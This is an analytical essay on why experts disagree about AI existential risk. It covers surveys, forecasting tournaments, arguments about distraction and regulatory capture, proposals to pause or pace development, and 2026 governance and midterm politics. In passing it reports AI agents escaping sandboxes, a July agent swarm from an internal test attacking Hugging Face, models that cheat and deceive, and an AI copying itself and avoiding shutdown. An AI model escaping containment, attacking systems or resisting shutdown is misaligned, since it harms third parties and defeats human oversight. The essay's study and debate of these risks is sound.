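Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, behind malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Its response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts. The result is compatible with AI Impacts' findings, though it seems to contradict them, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of disaster in some distant decade and still worry more about fraud this year. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and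 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals.

Other polls used a different outcome or deadline. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts, convened by researchers at MIT, that counted losses of as little as $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small online poll by the publication Cybernews. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting politics and economics.

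| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment (three wordings combined) | Mean 18.2% |
| Responsible AI UK | Over 4,000 AI researchers | Greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Experts and superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
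| MIT panel, late 2025 | 272 experts from many fields | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Major risk to humanity from self-improving AI within five years | 30.4% "very plausible" |

The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, and a report initially misstated one of the panel's forecasts. It gave 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it, would also have answered 23%. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that the institute corrected the wording after a critic objected.

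Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% and gives no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Averaging them would be misleading because the two men estimated different things.

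### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their views and their familiarity with ideas from safety research. The experts fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for achieving many different goals. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research.

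Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That seems sensible, but doubt about the danger could be the cause of experts' unfamiliarity with these concepts, since people who find a danger implausible don't read about it. An expert may also know the argument about the coffee robot without knowing what philosophers call it. The sample was also small, at 111 people.

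An adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, is a better test of whether ignorance explains the gap. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) describe one in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks in spring 2023, 11 worried AI experts and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, read and debated each other's arguments. At the end, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither side had moved much towards the other, so unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot be the main reason for this gap.

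### Facts or starting assumptions?

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, be expected to narrow the gap between the two groups by about one percentage point, from roughly twenty.

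The groups' different starting points help to explain this, because evidence multiplies the odds a person already accepts. The worried group's 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptics' 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. If both groups learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the worried group should go up to 71%, but the sceptics only to 1.2%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though they read the evidence in the same way.

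The sceptics started from lower odds because they thought that an extraordinary outcome needs extraordinary evidence, and that society usually changes slowly and adapts. The worried experts started from higher odds because they thought that building something cleverer than people is dangerous unless somebody shows otherwise. Both can point to history. None of hundreds of earlier technologies has wiped out humanity, but the record is much worse when a more capable species arrives. The moa of New Zealand died out within a couple of centuries of meeting people. No fact about 2030 will settle whether AI is more like an earlier technology or a more capable species.

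Much of the disagreement is about what will happen this century. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried experts 40%.

A good record of forecasting AI progress gives little guidance on whether a capable AI would turn against people. In 2025 the institute compared its 2022 forecasts with events. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. But participants who forecast the near term well were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others.

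Swoboda and colleagues conclude from the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. I would qualify this slightly, since two people who assign very different probabilities may both be reasonable given the evidence they have, but policy can't safely assume that either is right.

### The distraction argument

Some critics of the worried experts leave aside the size of the risk and argue that talking about extinction does harm now, because it draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance, false information and the treatment of workers. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects versions of this complaint. Critics say the talk "hijacks" the conversation, recruits students to the wrong problems and puts people sympathetic to the worry into government. One critic adds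 that members of an elite are free to worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would reach them too.

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into premises. They are not neutral, because one co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, company leaders who dominate policy discussions and ask to regulate themselves, companies that steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for future AI.
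2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of present AI.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains the increase more simply than fear does. Company leaders are prominent in policy discussions in most industries, and in tobacco and energy they played down the risks. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

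The reply on investment is right about 2023 but covers too little history. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what AI might do if others controlled it, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over similar concerns. Fear of dangerous AI therefore helped create two of the companies now racing to build it. Swoboda and colleagues' evidence about corporate messages is also weak. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased results from its image generator "unacceptable", but a company has to respond to its own scandals even if it would rather talk about something else.

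The second premise assumes that attention is a fixed quantity, which is sometimes nearly true. In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders side with the critics but still think a civilisation can deal with more than one problem at a time. Concern about one danger may even create interest in others, and newspaper coverage of several kinds of AI danger did grow together after ChatGPT. Many proposals, such as outside audits, serve both purposes, but some don't. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, would do little to stop an AI agent from hacking into a company.

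### An experiment with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its immediate harms or described its benefits. Participants then rated how much various risks concerned them.

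Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which was much stronger than concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain these findings. They also registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result.

This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't distract individuals from discrimination, at least for an hour or so. But the experiment doesn't test how parliamentary committees divide their time or how foundations divide their money. Both are limited, whereas a person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about discrimination.

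The critics' best case may be about funding, but it is hard to say what would prove it. Suppose donors spend $10 million a year on problems with AI, $8 million of it on present harms. Alarm about extinction then brings in new donors, the total grows to $30 million, and work on present harms gets $12 million. Its share has fallen from 80% to 40%, but it has $4 million more. Whether that counts as distraction depends on what the new donors would otherwise have funded. Bristow and colleagues note that the two sides disagree even about whether there is an imbalance. A proper test would track grants and committee time over several years and compare them with what would plausibly have happened without the alarm. I know of no study that has done this, so the claim that institutions have been distracted remains possible but unsupported.

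### Are the companies selling fear?

Some critics suspect that warnings about AI serve the industry's interests, in part through regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs several AI businesses, said in 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar charge that year in *Why AI Will Save the World*, comparing AI's critics to the coalition behind Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists wanted alcohol banned and bootleggers profited from the ban. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects that stories about all-powerful AI make the companies' products seem more impressive.

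They hardly form a camp. Whittaker wants tighter control of the industry, and Andreessen wants governments to leave it alone. But their argument has a common core:

1. Companies that sell AI warn that it could be catastrophic.
2. They gain from these warnings, through hype or through rules that small rivals can't afford.
3. They issue the warnings because of that gain.
4. So the public should discount the warnings.

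The first premise is true of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders signed the extinction statement. Meta's record is more mixed, and Nvidia's chief executive largely dismisses such fears.

The second version is plausible. Schneier and Sanders point out that the rules Altman and Mark Zuckerberg favoured in 2023 would be expensive to follow and would protect the leading companies. The cost of a licence would burden a start-up with ten employees far more than it would OpenAI. The hype version is less convincing as a long-term plan, because telling people that your product may kill them gets attention but also invites regulation and lawsuits and frightens customers.

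The companies' lobbying is some evidence against the third premise. In 2023, while Altman was telling senators that he favoured licences for powerful models, OpenAI was pressing European officials to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose systems. Schneier and Sanders describe other American companies doing the same. California's vetoed bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest developers rather than start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic was more favourable after amendments. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, paid into Leading the Future, a political fund of over $100 million that opposes strict state laws.

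The record suggests that companies, out of self-interest, support regulation in general and resist particular rules that would bind them. A company that wanted regulation to keep out rivals would hardly behave this way. This self-interest deserves criticism, but it gives no reason to think the companies invented the danger.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Even if every company were insincere, that would not explain the warnings from people outside the companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses that many signatories of the extinction statement are independent of industry. Bengio and Russell work at universities, and Hinton had already left Google. Most of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys would gain nothing from a licensing system.

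Researchers who are independent of industry may still depend on other funders, and wealthy donors who fear extinction have paid for a good deal of research on it. AI Impacts answers the charge that it pleases its funders by saying that money for surveys like its own is easy to find. This is only partly reassuring, because if alarming questions attract money easily, researchers may ask more of them. A better defence is that AI Impacts publishes its questions and reports how much their wording affects the answers.

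The testimony of AI company employees is open to doubt, and some of them admit it. In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced it. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade, which found its interviewees through its own contacts, admits they are not representative.

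A warning is more believable when the speaker gives something up to act on it. By that standard, the events of 2026 count against the capture argument. OpenAI shelved a model it had meant to sell, and Anthropic postponed its next training run while its competitors carried on. Both could have gotten publicity from a speech while giving up much less. But there were other motives too. OpenAI had to think about lawyers and investigators after an attack on another company's servers. The pauses also show only that the companies took specific failures seriously, such as agents leaving their sandboxes. Someone who believed none of the arguments about extinction might have paused for the same reasons.

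Andreessen and Ng have money in businesses that strict rules would hurt, just as Altman has money in one that some rules might protect. If a financial stake is a reason to discount warnings, it is also a reason to discount reassurances. That leaves the opinions of academics, who disagree, and evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's word, such as the agents' own records from July.

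## Pause, pace or accelerate: governments and voters

Governments have to choose a policy on AI while experts still disagree about how dangerous it is, and leaving the companies alone is also a policy. In 2026 politicians, campaigners and company leaders defended five main positions on what the state should do.

| Position | What the state would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses | Set rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine | The EU's rules on high-risk uses |
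| Oversee developers | Require risk reports, audits or outside evaluators at frontier companies | California's SB 53 |
| Set a common pace | Make every frontier company wait or stop at agreed points | Dario Amodei's outline for a law |
| Pause | Forbid the largest training runs | Dan Hendrycks's indefinite pause |
| Clear obstacles | Remove rules that slow AI companies down | The Trump administration's orders of 2025 |

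Someone can hold several of these positions at once. Amodei, for instance, wants both oversight and a common pace.

### Uses or developers

A law on uses governs how an employer may use AI to choose among job applicants, whichever model the software contains. It deals with harms that people can already document, and legislators don't have to guess what the next model will be able to do. But it does little about dangers that arise before a model has any customers. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test at OpenAI. Lawsuits have a different limit, because no court could award damages after an extinction. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks existing liability law could address some specific harms but would be inadequate for an existential risk.

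*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law under which overseers would examine the company instead of the customer. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Bank supervisors already work this way in some countries. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), the assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which would have included the prototype in the July attack.

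The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports all this but doubts that it would constrain companies much. A company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed little. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one as its real policy. Evaluators are also not getting the full access that companies promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. These are good reasons to give auditors the power to block a model, as Amodei's outline does, because a company that can't release a model until the auditor is satisfied has a reason to answer the auditor's questions.

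Another doubt concerns the motives of the companies asking for oversight. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, analysts and former government evaluators say the two companies seem to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own supervision. Amodei's November essay partly answers this doubt, because it makes two proposals that a company seeking light supervision would be unlikely to ask for. He wants a federal law that states could go beyond, and he would leave companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they had complied with the law.

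### A common pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the earlier of the two essays, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the July attack worried him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

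The pause letter of 2023 also asked for a delay, but Amodei thinks a delay made little sense then because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Studying the dangers of those models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

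His main proposal for slowing down is a waiting period. Once a company has trained a substantially more capable model, it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to develop the next one. The aim is to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which a model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor then does the same. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, even if building each one took no time. The 14-day wait that Anthropic now imposes on itself would allow up to 26.

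The rule limits the number of steps but not their size, so a company could respond by making each new model a bigger improvement on the last. That would be worse for safety if large jumps are harder to check. Amodei's outline therefore also lets regulators block the training or release of a model above certain capability thresholds if it lacks matching safeguards.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition pushes companies towards recklessness but objects to Amodei setting the pace. When Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay that applies equally to everyone preserves the leader's lead. This is an argument for public officials to set the pace, which Amodei has since proposed himself.

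Competitors who agree to hold back their products also face a legal difficulty, because they look like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination would therefore need government support. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want common standards too, but Portfolio reports that they would keep commercial and national competition as a check on the concentration of power.

Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, also favours slowing AI development now. In the introduction to his lectures, Christiano and Wiblin explain that this would give time to develop the security and governance needed to slow down more sharply later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build as fast as they can. Unlike Amodei, he doesn't run a company that might benefit, although he sits on the board of the foundation attached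 to OpenAI.

### Hendrycks, Hodak and the surveillance state

On 18 November, at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs. The moderator said he had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. According to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Hendrycks once preferred narrow technical rules but gave up on them because, he said, companies had spent years blocking them. He now thinks "a more blunt intervention" is necessary.

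Under his pause, AI companies could still sell the use of existing models and train narrow ones, such as voice models or AlphaFold. They could also spend the time making their models more reliable, closing the loopholes that let users bypass safeguards, and helping to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This position is attractive because it doesn't depend on measuring how safe a model is, which matters if nobody can yet show that the next generation is safe.

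Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Hodak's description seems exaggerated for the largest training runs today. They need at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and buildings that draw as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could find such buildings without reading anyone's messages. But Hendrycks wants the pause to be indefinite, and developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips now, and better methods cut that number by two thirds every year, it would need only about 1,200 after four years. Governments would then have to watch every medium-sized computer room in the world, and Hodak's description would start to be accurate. A short pause would avoid much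 of this problem, though it would have to produce results before it ended.

Inspectors would also have to police the exemptions by checking what a company was training, since a large run labelled as a voice model might be something else.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. thezvi points out that the first reason applies to an American pause that China doesn't join, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everybody. If he would still refuse, his case depends on the other two reasons. Hendrycks disputes the claim that companies can build AI safely.

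### The case for speed

Amodei himself gives a personal argument for going faster. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, warns that one state's law on how companies develop models can become a national law in practice, because a company won't build a separate model for Colorado. State legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions. The institute would rather see states repeal rules that prevent useful applications of AI, such as some occupational licensing requirements.

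This argument works better for ordinary products than for the dangers in dispute. If a company releases a poor translation program, its customers leave. The July agents harmed a company that was not a customer of their developer, OpenAI, and competitors had no way to punish OpenAI for that. The Cato Institute's point about conflicting state laws is fair, but a single federal law would solve that problem just as well as no law would.

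### From Bletchley to Paris

In late 2023 governments spoke cautiously about AI. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results. Two days later, at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

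California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, which is an argument for regulating uses. He also said smaller models could be just as dangerous, a reason to cover more developers.

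President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later told officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Anthropic responded to the summit by calling for more urgency about AI's risks and economic effects. It predicted that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027.

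The names of summits and institutes changed too. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, the Paris one the AI Action Summit, and the 2026 one in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The shift was somewhat smaller than the new names suggest, because both bodies went on testing models for dangerous abilities.

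American states did not follow the White House. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That September Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. Illinois also passed an AI law in 2026.

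### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Superintelligence Statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

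The same institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. The new statement replaced the time limit with conditions, which answers the complaint that six months might pass without anyone becoming safer. But the first condition is very hard to meet because experts disagree so widely. In practice the statement calls for an indefinite ban, and it doesn't explain who would enforce the ban or how to recognise superintelligence before building it.

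### What changed in 2026

By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown themselves. Amodei's first essay links its central phrase to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already described the speed of AI as the main difficulty for government. Anthropic published two policy frameworks with that essay, one calling for binding audits of frontier models and the other addressing job losses, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

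In response, Trump and the heads of six companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is a step towards Amodei's embedded evaluators, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that falls behind its rivals could drop the commitments when they matter most.

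A few days later Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, told Axios that the laboratories had to take responsibility for their risks. Stan (2026) also reports, in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, that he planned to propose a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. The two governments had agreed in September to open a channel for such incidents and to hold regular talks. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as Reuters reported. Such a channel can help contain an incident that has already begun, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

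In under twenty months, American officials went from refusing to discuss safety in Paris to putting "Super Intelligence" in the titles of two agreements. Their policy changed much less, since neither agreement requires companies to do anything.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union does have binding rules. Since August 2025 a company that offers a new general-purpose model there has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, the company must also:

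- notify the European Commission
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The second power resembles the blocking power in Amodei's outline, but it mostly applies once a model is on the European market. The rules don't require permission to train a model or limit the pace of development, and a company that documents and tests its work properly may build a model as capable as it likes.

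### The midterms of 3 November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and some of the best-known winners had campaigned against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes an internal Republican memo that described data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium on new data centres, defeated Governor Greg Abbott.

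Abdul El-Sayed, who won the Senate race in Michigan, went well beyond data centres. Curi reports that he wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. He also presented AI as a jobs and affordability issue, so his victory doesn't show that voters wanted the ban.

Campaign spending had less effect than donors hoped. Two rival networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but Curi found that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI. According to Chow, the groups favouring faster development struggled to turn spending into victories.

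Voters also decided 41 local ballot contests on data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them, so accounts that describe 40 successful restrictions aren't quite right. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement. Ohio's bans were local, in 11 municipalities by Truthout's count, although Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* mentions an "outright ban" in the state. The lopsided results are impressive, but they come from places where people already cared enough to put the question on a ballot.

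It is uncertain how much all this contributed to the Democratic victory. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in Talking Points Memo by the researchers who ran it, 48% of opponents of data centres intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But people often adopt the opinions of candidates they already like, and Trump had loudly supported data centres.

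A simpler explanation for the result is that voters were reacting to Trump and the economy. CBS News (2026), analyzing its exit polls, called the election a referendum on Trump and found that people who thought the economy was bad voted Democratic. In the much larger AP Voter Poll, most voters said inflation had caused them at least moderate hardship (WHYY, *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump*, 2026). *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a coalition united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most.

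### How 23% and 1% can both be right

Polls on AI's importance to voters seem to contradict each other. In CNN's voter poll, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote. Truthout cites an NBC News exit poll in which 56% called them a crucial or major factor. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal studied what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, in which less than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked 10th out of 11.

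| Poll | What people did | Result for AI and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Rated the issue by itself | 56% crucial or major |
| CNN | Rated the issue by itself | 23% crucial |
| Gallup | Compared issues | 10th of 11 |
| New York Times/Siena | Named the most important issue | Under 1% |
| Cygnal | Gave what drove their vote | 1% |

The difference is mainly in how the question is asked. The percentages add up to 100 when voters have to pick one issue, but may add up to several hundred when voters rate each issue separately, because they can call all of them crucial.

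Suppose 23 out of 100 voters call AI crucial, and all 23 also call the cost of living crucial. If a pollster asks them to pick one issue, 22 choose the cost of living and one chooses AI. AI's share is then 23% on the first question and 1% on the second, though nobody has changed their mind. CBS News (2026) used both kinds of question in its exit poll, and the economy came first when voters had to choose.

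Questions about opinion are different again, because respondents give up nothing by answering. In CNN's poll, 57% of voters said AI would mostly hurt society. In an October poll of all Americans for ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% said it was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). The polling centre AP-NORC found that 81% considered human control of AI extremely or very important. Few people seem likely to answer that human control doesn't matter, so the result would be more useful to politicians if the question had included a trade-off, such as slower medical research.

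The 1% figure is the better guide to why Democrats won, because it shows what mattered most to people. The ratings and opinions are more useful for predicting whether voters would welcome a new law. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

At DealBook, Hendrycks said the midterms had shown how strongly voters feel about AI, which gives politicians room to discuss a pause. Polls support his claim that politicians have room, since most voters will sympathize with one who proposes strict rules. There is less support in the polls for his claim that voters feel strongly. A senator who ignores a majority's dislike of AI risks little if hardly anyone votes on the issue, and well-funded lobbies then have more influence.

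### Data centres, jobs or superintelligence

The evidence is clearest on data centres. In the August survey, 65% opposed having one built in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Respondents explained their answers in their own words rather than choosing from a list.

| Reason for opposing data centres | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage, including water use | 28% |
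| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Quality of life, including noise | 15% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Most of these people objected to living near a large building that uses a lot of water, and might have objected to a paper mill for the same reasons. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to help society were more open to having a data centre in their area. In focus groups, people told Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, that the buildings were "soulless" and that "nobody actually works" in them. Some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he explained that data centres run services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine.

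The evidence that voters worried about jobs comes mostly from campaigners. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Michigan and Texas, met young union members who feared spending years and borrowing money to learn a trade that AI would then take over. He thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI did than about a world that was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. We can't tell from such accounts how common the worry was, but they fit the employment figures for young workers. Mamo admitted that nobody yet had a robust policy for it.

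Superintelligence is the weakest candidate. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building it, but people can give a pollster an opinion on a subject they haven't thought about before or since. A vote against a local data centre isn't a vote against superintelligence either. If a town in Ohio refuses one, a company can build it elsewhere, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

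### A comparison with South Korea

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The median across the countries was 34%, and South Korea had the lowest figure, 16%.

Yet South Korea has a national AI law and the United States doesn't. The Korean law, which took effect in January 2026, sets duties for high-impact uses, such as medical devices and loan decisions, and requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks. The government presents it as a way to promote the industry and make AI trustworthy, so confidence in AI may have made the law easier to pass. In the United States, a Democratic Congress now faces a president who prefers self-regulation. The Cato Institute expects broad federal rules to stall,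 although the parties might agree on narrower questions such as privacy, surveillance and autonomous weapons.
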